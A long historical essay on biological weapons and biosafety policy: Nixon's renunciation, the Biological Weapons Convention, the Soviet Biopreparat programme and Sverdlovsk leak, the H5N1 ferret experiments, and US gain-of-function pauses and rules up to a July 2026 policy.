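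The 1976 guidelines are still in force, after many revisions, but NIH plans to replace them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on 19 August, contains a draft policy that would cover laboratory research on any biological hazard to people, including natural pathogens and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms. NIH says the policy would remove "red tape" for low-risk work. The broader scope would correct an oddity dating from the Berg letter of 1974. Scientists were worried about a new technique, so the rules applied to organisms made with it, even though natural pathogens could be far more dangerous.

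Comments closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version. NIH would still enforce it through funding. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to follow the rules in all its biomedical research, whoever pays for it. Private laboratories that take no NIH money would remain exempt, as in 1976, and NIH has asked for ideas on how to encourage them to comply voluntarily.

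## Biological weapons, 1969–1992: the United States stops and the Soviet Union expands

The United States had already given up biological weapons by the time biologists met at Asilomar to discuss accidents. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate". Three months later he renounced toxins as well, the poisons that living things make. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research, such as work on vaccines.

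Nixon was closing a large programme that had run since the Second World War and that few Americans had heard of. The documentary *The Living Weapon* describes it as "fueled by fear and insulated with secrecy". The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg calls the decision to close it "highly unusual and unanticipated" in his testimony to a congressional committee, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

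### Why Nixon ended the American programme

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, spent much of 1969 reviewing the policy. He consulted, among others, Matthew Meselson, a biologist he knew from Harvard. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), the two ran into each other at an airport. Meselson had already persuaded more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against such weapons.

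Meselson's main argument was about cost. In 1963, while advising the government on arms control, he had visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons base in Maryland, and asked why the country wanted these weapons. An officer told him that they would be much cheaper than nuclear ones. He thought this was an excellent reason not to develop them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had nothing to gain from showing poorer countries how to kill as many people for less money.

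Meselson treated fear of rivals, which usually makes developers hurry, as a reason to stop, because rivals were likely to learn from the American programme. Later evidence suggests he was right. Leitenberg says that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American work. The Soviet programme had also gained from the writings of Theodor Rosebury, an American scientist who published on biological weapons soon after the war. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design that Washington had declassified.

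In public Nixon gave a different reason, which was that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. An epidemic would be a shared danger because it could spread back to the country that started it. But the American arsenal relied mostly on diseases that don't readily pass from person to person, so Nixon's argument applied more to the weapons that further research might produce than to those the army already had.

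The generals had little use for those weapons in any case, because an infection takes days to make soldiers ill and a change in the weather can ruin an attack. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet weapons laboratory in the 1980s, had similar doubts about the Soviet weapons. He told Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, that an army could win or lose a battle before anyone fell sick.

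Nixon gave up a biological weapons programme that worked. According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he ended it just when it "had finally reached fruition" after 25 years. The army's large trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had shown that such weapons could cover a wide area. But they were unnecessary, because the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that if anybody used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em".

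Nixon also had political reasons. People were protesting the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial. Giving up biological weapons answered some critics while letting the army keep the tear gas, the herbicides and its chemical weapons.

Scientists supplied some of the best arguments for stopping, but the government had little to lose by doing so. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had also said that the country was safe without it, and Truman had ignored them. By 1969 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, and only the Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly defended keeping the biological ones.

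Unlike the fear of recombinant DNA, the fear of biological weapons did not come from the people doing the work. Bill Patrick, who developed weapons at Fort Detrick, said in NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors* that he and his colleagues had felt patriotic and that he had worked "without any qualms". He came to think Nixon had probably been right.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain, which no longer had biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. Until then negotiators had dealt with biological and chemical weapons together, and the Soviet Union at first opposed separating them. It dropped its objection in 1971 and settled the final wording with the United States. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, a few weeks after the Asilomar meeting.

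The convention's ban depends on purpose. Members may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes or toxins in types or quantities that they cannot justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers any equipment designed to use them as weapons. Members must destroy any banned items they have or convert them to peaceful use, and must not pass them on to anyone.

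According to Leitenberg, two important parts of the British draft, on-site verification and a ban on research, did not survive the American and Soviet negotiations. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors since the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States had less reason to insist on inspections because it had already disarmed and thought the weapons had little military value. A ban on research would also have been awkward, because scientists study the same dangerous microbes to make vaccines. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the main Soviet weapons organisation, calls work that could serve either vaccines or weapons a "dark zone" in the Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, which uses his original name.

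A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States both had vetoes. Other countries also could not detect a violation from a distance, the way Fermi and Rabi had hoped to detect hydrogen bomb tests, because a biological weapons factory looks much like a vaccine factory from outside.

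### How Soviet scientists sold a weapons programme

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928, and by the late 1960s its programme was in trouble. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later joined it, claimed that it was achieving so little that the military considered closing it. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made the programme unnecessary, a view much like that of Nixon's advisers. Soviet biology was also weak. Until 1964 Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and few Soviet microbiologists understood molecular biology.

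Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and ambitious chemist, followed Western research closely and wanted to catch up with it. He became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and soon afterwards one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. Aleksandr Baev, a colleague in the academy, recalled taking notice when Jonathan Beckwith's team isolated a bacterial gene in 1969. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov probably learned of the new biology in much the same way.

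Ovchinnikov seems to have decided that the leadership would fund biology more readily for weapons than for medicine. He reportedly said that nobody on the Central Committee would fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed former weapons scientists for a history of the programme, and nearly all of them named Ovchinnikov as the man who won over the leadership. Several added that he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted power, and money to give to the scientists he favoured.

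In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum modelled on one in which a physicist had urged Stalin to build nuclear weapons. This account comes from Pasechnik, who had only heard about the memorandum from friends. Zilinskas believes Ovchinnikov also warned that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to create new pathogens. Frisch and Peierls had also argued from what a rival could do, but they were sincerely afraid, whereas Ovchinnikov may just have known which argument would work.

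His most useful ally was General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had run the programme since the 1950s and had to fend off officers who wanted to close it. The decision was largely up to the military, because Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked thinking about weapons and left most such questions to the defence ministry. The General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in nuclear forces, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops had fought along the border. Some former weapons scientists thought the weapons were for killing Americans who had survived a nuclear war. Many others thought they were for use against China, whose population was so much larger.

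Leitenberg says the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. Zilinskas puts the decision between 1969 and 1971, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* dates Brezhnev's secret decree launching the new work to 1973. These dates can all be right if the leadership approved the idea first and worked out the details later. If Leitenberg is right, the Soviet Union signed the convention about four months after approving work that the convention banned.

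### Biopreparat

Most of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that answered to the defence ministry. It also made real medicines, which helped to hide the weapons work. Its civilian cover let its scientists do genetic engineering and deal with Western colleagues without attracting much suspicion. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran other parts of the programme.

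Estimates of the Soviet programme's size vary. Pasechnik said that Biopreparat had 25,000 employees in the 1980s and a budget of 100 million roubles a year. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives Alibek's figures of 40,000 people in Biopreparat, about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers, and 70,000 in the whole programme. NTI gives 30,000 to 40,000 for Biopreparat, about 65,000 overall and a budget of up to 200 million roubles.

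The estimates differ partly because they count different things. By 1990 Biopreparat had about 38 sites, some of which had nothing to do with weapons. A technician who spent most of the year making antibiotics might appear in one total and not in another. The estimates also depend heavily on defectors, because Russia has released no figures of its own, but even the lowest estimate implies an enormous programme.

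It's less clear what all these people achieved. Leitenberg says that in 1990 the stockpiles still held older, unmodified strains. He also says Soviet bombers could not have delivered them to the United States beyond Alaska, and he found no evidence of a missile warhead that could. But Alibek says the intended targets included large American cities such as New York and Chicago. If Leitenberg is right about the delivery systems, the United States lost little safety by giving up its own weapons.

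### What the Soviet scientists feared

Pasechnik was 37 or 38 when the government offered him his own institute in Leningrad in 1975. Nobody told him directly what it was for, and he worked out its purpose from secret documents he received later. He said he learned that the work broke a treaty only after he defected, and that he left out of "disgust". Many of his colleagues were cynical and saw no reason to give up well-paid jobs.

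Alibek, a physician, took command of a weapons factory in Kazakhstan at the age of 32. He later said that a doctor had no right to do such work, and that he tried to avoid it and couldn't. Both men were speaking after they had changed sides, when they had good reason to emphasize their consciences. But Alibek also told NOVA that in 1986 he was a little disappointed by how little his factory could produce, which he probably didn't invent, since it doesn't make him look better.

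The programme's managers worked hard to make its scientists fear the United States. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had sat through KGB briefings, which taught them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude. Alibek believed them until December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and saw that they were derelict. He told Frontline that a Russian general had threatened to dismiss members of the delegation who failed to find evidence of an American programme. Alibek reported that no such programme existed, and then resigned. When he met Patrick in the United States the next year, he was still "not absolutely sure" that this was true.

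Fear of accidents affected how the scientists worked. Pasechnik's institute stood in the middle of a city, so it used harmless vaccine strains and left the dangerous ones to more remote sites. But the fear seems to have had much less influence on the decision to make the weapons. When an interviewer asked Alibek whether a contagious disease might spread back to the Soviet Union, he said the planners were thinking of a total war, in which nobody would have worried about several hundred thousand dead Russians.

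### Did American lies feed the Soviet programme?

Soviet officials had seen some evidence that the United States had stopped. Foreign reporters watched the army dispose of its weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited buildings that the Americans were converting into cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. Many Soviet officials came to believe that the weapons work had moved to a university or a drug company, and no tour could have ruled that out.

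Sakharov thought Stalin would have been just as suspicious of an American promise not to build the hydrogen bomb. But in the case of biological weapons, American intelligence was partly to blame for the suspicion.

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence, hoping to mislead Soviet scientists. After Nixon's announcement they also used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish". He says the National Security Council and the CIA learned of it only in early 1971 and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

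The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, suggested that the deception had backfired. According to Garthoff, the false reports were passed on by several people, including Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who was working for the Americans. Garthoff relied largely on timing, since the Soviet leadership stepped up its work soon afterwards. In the index to closed Central Committee files, he also found a reference to a secret decree of August 1967 that reviewed the evidence of American work on chemical and biological weapons and called for matching Soviet preparations. The leadership had therefore responded to reports about the Americans at least once before, though in 1967 the United States did have a programme.

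Leitenberg concluded in 2014 that the disinformation did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior weapons scientists, and he had Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, which contain no reference to the American messages. He also noted that Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme.

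This evidence doesn't establish his conclusion. The documents begin about fifteen years after the decision, and by then nobody needed to explain why the programme existed. Zilinskas says even Biopreparat managers lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions. The dates don't settle the question either, because the false messages reached Moscow before the end of 1971 as well as before 1973. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious in their 2012 history, which says the disinformation may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. It could have done that without changing the decision.

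Leitenberg still has the better case, mainly because the expansion had other causes. Ovchinnikov wanted money for biology, and Smirnov wanted to save his programme. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength, which helped get new weapons funded. Zilinskas thinks its chiefs must have known that Nixon had kept his word, but they had little reason to tell the officers deciding what to build. Soviet readers could also misread honest American publications. In 1970 a US Army journal ran an article speculating about weapons that would harm some ethnic groups more than others. In the Soviet Union, such an article would nearly always have meant that the government approved of the idea.

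The American lies were probably unnecessary, then, but they may have given Smirnov one more report to show doubtful colleagues. To find out, historians would need the intelligence reports and General Staff papers from around 1969 to 1973. Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme, and the Soviet military's records of it remain secret.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979

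In the spring of 1979, workers at a military factory in Sverdlovsk, a large city in the Ural Mountains, removed a filter from an exhaust pipe and didn't put it back. By Alibek's account, the next shift started production without noticing, and anthrax spores escaped for between a few minutes and an hour and a half. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it. NTI says the leak infected at least 77 people and killed between 66 and 68. Alibek guessed that tens of thousands would have died if the wind had blown towards the rest of the city.

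The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Alibek told Frontline that they lied to hide a breach of the convention and to keep the public from learning that a careless military factory had poisoned its neighbours. American intelligence suspected the real cause, but some American scientists found the meat story believable. Meselson, who had studied the case for the US government, later said that there had been "no conclusive evidence". He could not investigate in the city until 1992, when he led a team of Western scientists there. They concluded that the spores had come from the military site.

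The accident ended production at the Sverdlovsk factory but not the programme. The government moved the work to a more remote site at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where Alibek later took charge. It had responded similarly to an earlier accident. In 1937 a scientist caught plague during a vaccine experiment, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died, and the Kremlin moved the institute to a more remote site on an island. The Sverdlovsk leak should have been the best argument against the programme, but the government hid it, and most of the people in a position to object never learned what had happened.

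Alibek believes that the programme would have ended by the mid-1980s if the United States had pressed as hard in 1979 as it did in 1990. That seems doubtful, because the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and relations were soon so bad that Washington had few favours left to withdraw. Even in 1990, when the Soviet leader badly wanted Western goodwill, the pressure did not produce a confession.

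### How the secret came out, 1989–1992

Pasechnik defected to Britain during a business trip in late 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western governments had suspected. From May 1990 to July 1991, American and British leaders and senior officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev denied that it existed, but Politburo papers show that he knew about it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (National Security Archive, 2010) describes records of the Soviet leadership debating how to keep it hidden.

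The cover-up had started before Pasechnik left. Alibek says that in 1986 or 1987 the government asked Biopreparat whether it could let foreigners into some of its sites without revealing what they were for. Many managers thought this was impossible. The Politburo also discussed destroying the stockpiles and keeping everything else, so that the Soviet Union could restart production later. When American and British visitors saw some of the sites in 1991, their hosts denied any work on biological weapons.

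Gorbachev may not have been able to close the programme even if he had tried. His generals lied to him about it, and he was dealing with food shortages, rebellious republics and German reunification. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and banned it that April. In August the British foreign secretary and the American secretary of state wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that some of the work seemed to be continuing "covertly and without his knowledge". In September Russia agreed to open its sites to inspection, but the military laboratories stayed closed, and talks on access collapsed in 1996.

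Alibek reached the United States in 1992, and Patrick helped to debrief him. When Patrick heard how much the Soviet factories could produce, he put his head down on the table and said, "Oh, my God." Alibek was just as surprised to find that he already knew almost everything about the old American programme. The United States, the more open country, had kept its promise, but the Soviet Union had not believed it. It took two defectors to reveal how badly the Soviet Union had broken its own promise for nearly twenty years.

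Russia now says that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme. Leitenberg writes that the United States was still questioning Russia's conduct in its compliance reports in 2014. By 2022 the State Department had concluded that Russia was running an offensive programme in violation of the convention.

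## Pauses on gain-of-function research, 2011–2026

Soviet scientists secretly made pathogens more dangerous for use as weapons. In 2011, two university virologists announced that they had made a deadly flu virus more contagious, and said their aim was to help prevent a pandemic.

### The ferret experiments

The virus was H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it. The true death rate was probably lower, since mild cases could easily go unnoticed. Almost all those infected had caught it from birds. It hardly ever spread between people, and virologists disagreed about whether it could evolve to do so more easily.

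Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, separately altered the H5N1 virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. The US government helped fund both projects. The results suggested that H5N1 could cause a human pandemic, which was a useful warning, but two laboratories now had a virus that might start one. Fouchier, who described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, told *Science* that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

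Some people feared that the virus would escape, and others feared that someone would read the papers and make it on purpose. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of scientists and security experts that advises the US government, asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details. American physicists had agreed to something similar in 1940, but they were hiding their results from a likely enemy. Health officials in countries with bird flu had good reason to want the details, which they could use to look for the same changes in wild viruses.

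Fouchier then explained that none of the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had died. In March 2012 the board reversed its position and backed publication, voting unanimously for a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

### The voluntary moratorium of 2012

On 20 January 2012, while the board and the journals were still arguing, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause. They would not do work likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the strains that already spread between ferrets, but they would continue to study how easily natural strains spread.

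Their letter differs from the one Paul Berg and his colleagues published in 1974. Berg had been unable to convince himself that his experiment was safe, while the flu researchers wrote of "a perceived fear" that the viruses might escape and assured the public that their laboratories were secure. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments discuss it. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm, so the researchers gave up less than it might seem.

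The 60-day pause lasted a year. In February 2012, a small meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu researchers, recommended extending it, and governments were slow to decide on safety rules. On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers declared the moratorium over in countries that had decided on their rules. The United States had not, so laboratories there and US-funded laboratories elsewhere had to wait. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that on 21 February the US government released two documents setting out new policies for work on H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins. Before funding a ferret experiment of this kind, officials now had to consider whether a safer method could answer the same question.

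Several critics thought the year had been wasted. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, complained that flu researchers had mostly talked to one another. Nobody had produced a serious estimate of the risk. The researchers who had called the pause also decided when to end it, and they did so without persuading the people who had been worried.

### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

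In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, admitted it might have exposed about 75 of its staff to live anthrax because one of its laboratories had sent out samples without making sure the bacteria were dead. On 1 July workers clearing a storeroom on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Later that month the CDC disclosed that one of its flu laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild strain with H5N1 and sent it to a poultry laboratory.

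These accidents made nobody ill, and none involved a gain-of-function experiment. But they happened at some of the country's best-equipped laboratories, which made it harder to argue that more dangerous viruses would be safe there. On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). SARS and MERS are caused by coronaviruses and had led to deadly outbreaks since 2002.

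The pause did not apply to testing natural strains, unless the tests were likely to strengthen them. Computer modelling and work on isolated genes could also continue. An agency head could exempt a project that was urgently needed for public health or national security. The U.S. Government explained that November that it had stopped work it funded under contract, but had only asked researchers who already had grants to stop. It also asked privately funded scientists to pause their work.

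NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected. By December 2017, according to NIH director Francis Collins, the pause had stopped 21 projects, and NIH had allowed ten of them to resume, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers had a strong case for resuming. The natural virus doesn't infect ordinary mice, and they wanted a strain that did so they could test drugs and vaccines.

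Officials had planned on six months of discussion and three months to write a policy, but the pause lasted 38 months. NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, about $1 million to assess the risks and benefits, which it did in a report of more than 1,000 pages. The firm mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones and avoided estimating the absolute chance of a pandemic, because it had too little evidence about how often laboratory workers make mistakes. In May 2016 the biosecurity board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

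### Two estimates of the risk

Scientists had been publicly divided over this research since the summer of 2014. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail experiments that created potential pandemic viruses until someone had assessed the risks, and suggested a modern version of Asilomar. Scientists for Science replied that such work was already well regulated and was needed to understand how microbes cause disease. Fouchier and Kawaoka joined Scientists for Science.

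In that December's *mBio*, a microbiology journal, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, tried to put a number on the danger. They started with American records of high-containment laboratories, which showed about two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of laboratory work. Studies of how flu spreads suggested that a single infected worker would have a 5 to 60 per cent chance of starting a large outbreak. The chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year is then:

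0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, or about 0.1 per cent

A pandemic of a virus like H5N1 could kill from millions of people to more than a billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a year of gain-of-function research on such a virus in one laboratory would kill between 2,000 and 1.4 million people on average, though in nearly every year it would kill no one.

Fouchier objected that their figures came from laboratories handling other microbes, often with weaker precautions. His staff were vaccinated against H5N1, wore respirators, and had antiviral drugs and a quarantine plan. Taking these precautions into account, he calculated that his laboratory would set off a chain of infections less than once in 33 billion years.

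Fouchier was right that a purpose-built flu laboratory is safer than an average one, so Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure may well be too high for his. But his own figure is not believable. He multiplied the safeguards' failure probabilities as if they were independent, and one mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. The poultry researchers of 2014 received H5N1 in a sample labelled as a mild strain, so the precautions at the CDC laboratory that sent it did not protect them. Ord and colleagues' warning about safety calculations also applies. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that Fouchier's argument is badly wrong, that chance matters far more than the number he calculated.

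Earlier outbreaks also supported the concern about accidents. In 1977 a flu strain that had vanished twenty years earlier came back almost unchanged, probably from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and spread around the world. SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. The Beijing escape infected nine people and killed one.

The benefits were just as hard to measure. Virologists who supported the experiments said the results showed which mutations to look for in wild viruses, and American officials did use the ferret findings when they ranked bird flu strains by risk. Lipsitch thought the findings were of little practical use, because a mutation that makes one strain more contagious may do nothing in another, and countries with bad outbreaks in poultry often sequence viruses too late to act on the result.

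The virologists did have a reason to hurry, but they were racing against natural evolution. If H5N1 was going to become contagious anyway, stopping the laboratory work meant giving up a warning. This argument is better than Teller's about Stalin in one respect, because a virus cannot mistake American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. It is weaker in another, because researchers don't have to create the most dangerous version of a virus before it evolves naturally. They can develop a vaccine first without that version, provided they have a safer way to do so.

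### A review panel that reviewed very little

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the US health department adopted a new review framework. The framework covered work expected to create or use an "enhanced" pathogen that was likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill. The funding agency would send such proposals to a department panel, which would weigh the risks against the benefits and ask whether a safer experiment would do. Surveillance and vaccine production were exempt.

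Two of the first projects the panel approved were Kawaoka's and Fouchier's. The public learned this from *Science* in early 2019, months after the decision, and the department did not publish the panel's reasoning or its members' names. Lipsitch and Inglesby protested. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged.

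The panel could judge only what the agencies sent it, and the agencies were using a narrow definition. In May 2024 the Biden administration tried to fix this with a policy that replaced the phrase "gain of function", which it considered too vague, with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explains. Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus. He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects. Britschgi objects that the policy still let agencies like NIH decide which of the experiments they funded needed the tougher review.

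### The executive order of May 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced it and gave officials 120 days to write another. Until then, work that met the order's definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research" had to stop.

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued two days later, gives the definition. It covers research on an infectious agent or toxin that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes:

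- making the agent more harmful
- weakening people's immune response to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or has been eradicated

The 2014 pause had applied to three kinds of virus, but this one could apply to any pathogen, and much ordinary research comes close to something on the list. Tuberculosis researchers, for example, study how the bacterium becomes resistant to drugs. Experts quoted in *Science* called the wording vague and too broad. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter control for years, supported the order only cautiously, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

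On 18 June NIH announced that it would end its support for such work in "countries of concern" and countries with poor oversight, and suspend it everywhere else. It would accept no requests for exceptions. In July it suspended 40 projects, and the list drew wide criticism. According to Britschgi, many of the projects involved bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a fierce critic of gain-of-function work, had called the order a "major step". He now accused NIH's virology staff of sabotaging the order by not reporting their own projects, and said that dozens of SARS, MERS and bird flu studies should have been on the list.

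NIH gave a different explanation, which OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH said staff at its infectious disease institute had identified the projects that might fit the definition, then "inappropriately" removed those they judged harmless. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list. That would explain why low-risk projects were suspended, but not why so few virus studies were on the list to begin with.

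Mark Harrington of the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, said that studying a pathogen "involves working on the pathogen" and that such a broad reading would end many necessary studies. The American Society for Microbiology organised a letter of protest, pointing out that the suspended work had already been through a high level of review.

The September deadline passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised NIH on the drafts until it let him go in August, said officials had mostly argued about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds.

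### The policy of July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. The definition keeps the seven outcomes and adds harm to animals and plants, and a footnote counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous. The policy also covers work with a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes, even if the researcher doesn't intend it.

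Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes falls into a separate category, which the government may still fund after a review. The process has several steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project might qualify and signs a statement to that effect.
2. If it might, a committee of at least five specialists at the researcher's institution helps to write an assessment of risks and benefits, along with a plan for reducing the risks.
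3. A single national review body examines the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
4. The funding agency decides.

The plan has to change the experiment so that it will not become dangerous gain-of-function research. Better containment alone, the answer at Asilomar, is not enough. The national body is supposed to be an "independent third party", but federal agencies will set it up and its members will include officials. It may check up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is not covered, which is an improvement on 2017, when the panel saw only what the agencies chose to send.

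A researcher whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report the danger within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules may lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and the violation may count against their employer too. Funding recipients must accept that compliance is a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses.

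With penalties like these, researchers need to know which category their work is in, and the policy makes that difficult. It bans experiments with a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes, but allows, after review, those that "could potentially" produce one if experts think the chance is more than trivial. It gives no number or worked example to separate the two. A footnote to the definition of the banned category also says that the benefits of research towards vaccines and drugs should be weighed against the possible harm, which is hard to reconcile with an outright ban. ASM (2026) called the distinction between the categories "ambiguous as written" and predicted that a ban on "swaths of research" would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign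 collaboration* that the government should spend money on safe laboratories and training instead.

The policy went further than some supporters of stricter rules had expected. In 2025 Ebright had feared that it would cover only research in China and other countries of concern, which he said would be "a tragic error". Nickels's worries proved partly justified. The national body will report on its recommendations each year, but it can omit anything that might compromise national security or business secrets. Agencies may also request a faster review in an emergency or when a project is critical to national security, but they cannot skip the review.

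Much now depends on how agencies interpret the wording, and they don't seem to have published their guidance yet. The policy, dated 20 July, gives them 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, a deadline that passed in mid-November, although another passage gives departments 180 days. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, still has the policy under "future" changes and advises institutions to keep watching. Projects flagged in 2025 remain paused at NIH until the guidance and the review body are in place.

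### Whose fear was it?

The 2012 pause was the only one the experimenters imposed on themselves, and they seem to have feared the reaction of the public and of governments most. The pause still had some value, because they gave up a year of work in a competitive field. But people who stop mainly to calm others down are likely to start again once they have explained themselves, which is more or less what happened.

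In 2014 the scientists who feared the research, such as Lipsitch, studied epidemics and did not make viruses themselves. They had been worried for three years, but officials acted only after accidents in the government's own laboratories.

The 2025 order came from politicians. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, have both said that gain-of-function research in Wuhan created the virus that caused COVID-19. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus came from. In his department's statement announcing the 2026 policy, Kennedy said that the government had a duty to protect Americans and "not fund research that could put them at risk".

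Each pause was broader than the one before, and the people imposing it had less to lose from it. The flu researchers limited their pause precisely to one virus and one property, but they were never likely to conclude that the work should end. Kennedy and Bhattacharya could consider ending it, but they also suspended tuberculosis studies while, if Ebright is right, dozens of more worrying projects continued.

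### Foreign laboratories and private money

There is little evidence that pauses have moved gain-of-function research elsewhere, as critics often warn they will, partly because nobody counts such moves. Laboratories outside the West certainly had the skill to do the work. In 2013 a group in Harbin, China, reported making hybrids of bird flu and human flu that spread between guinea pigs. But the group had its own programme, which did not depend on an American pause.

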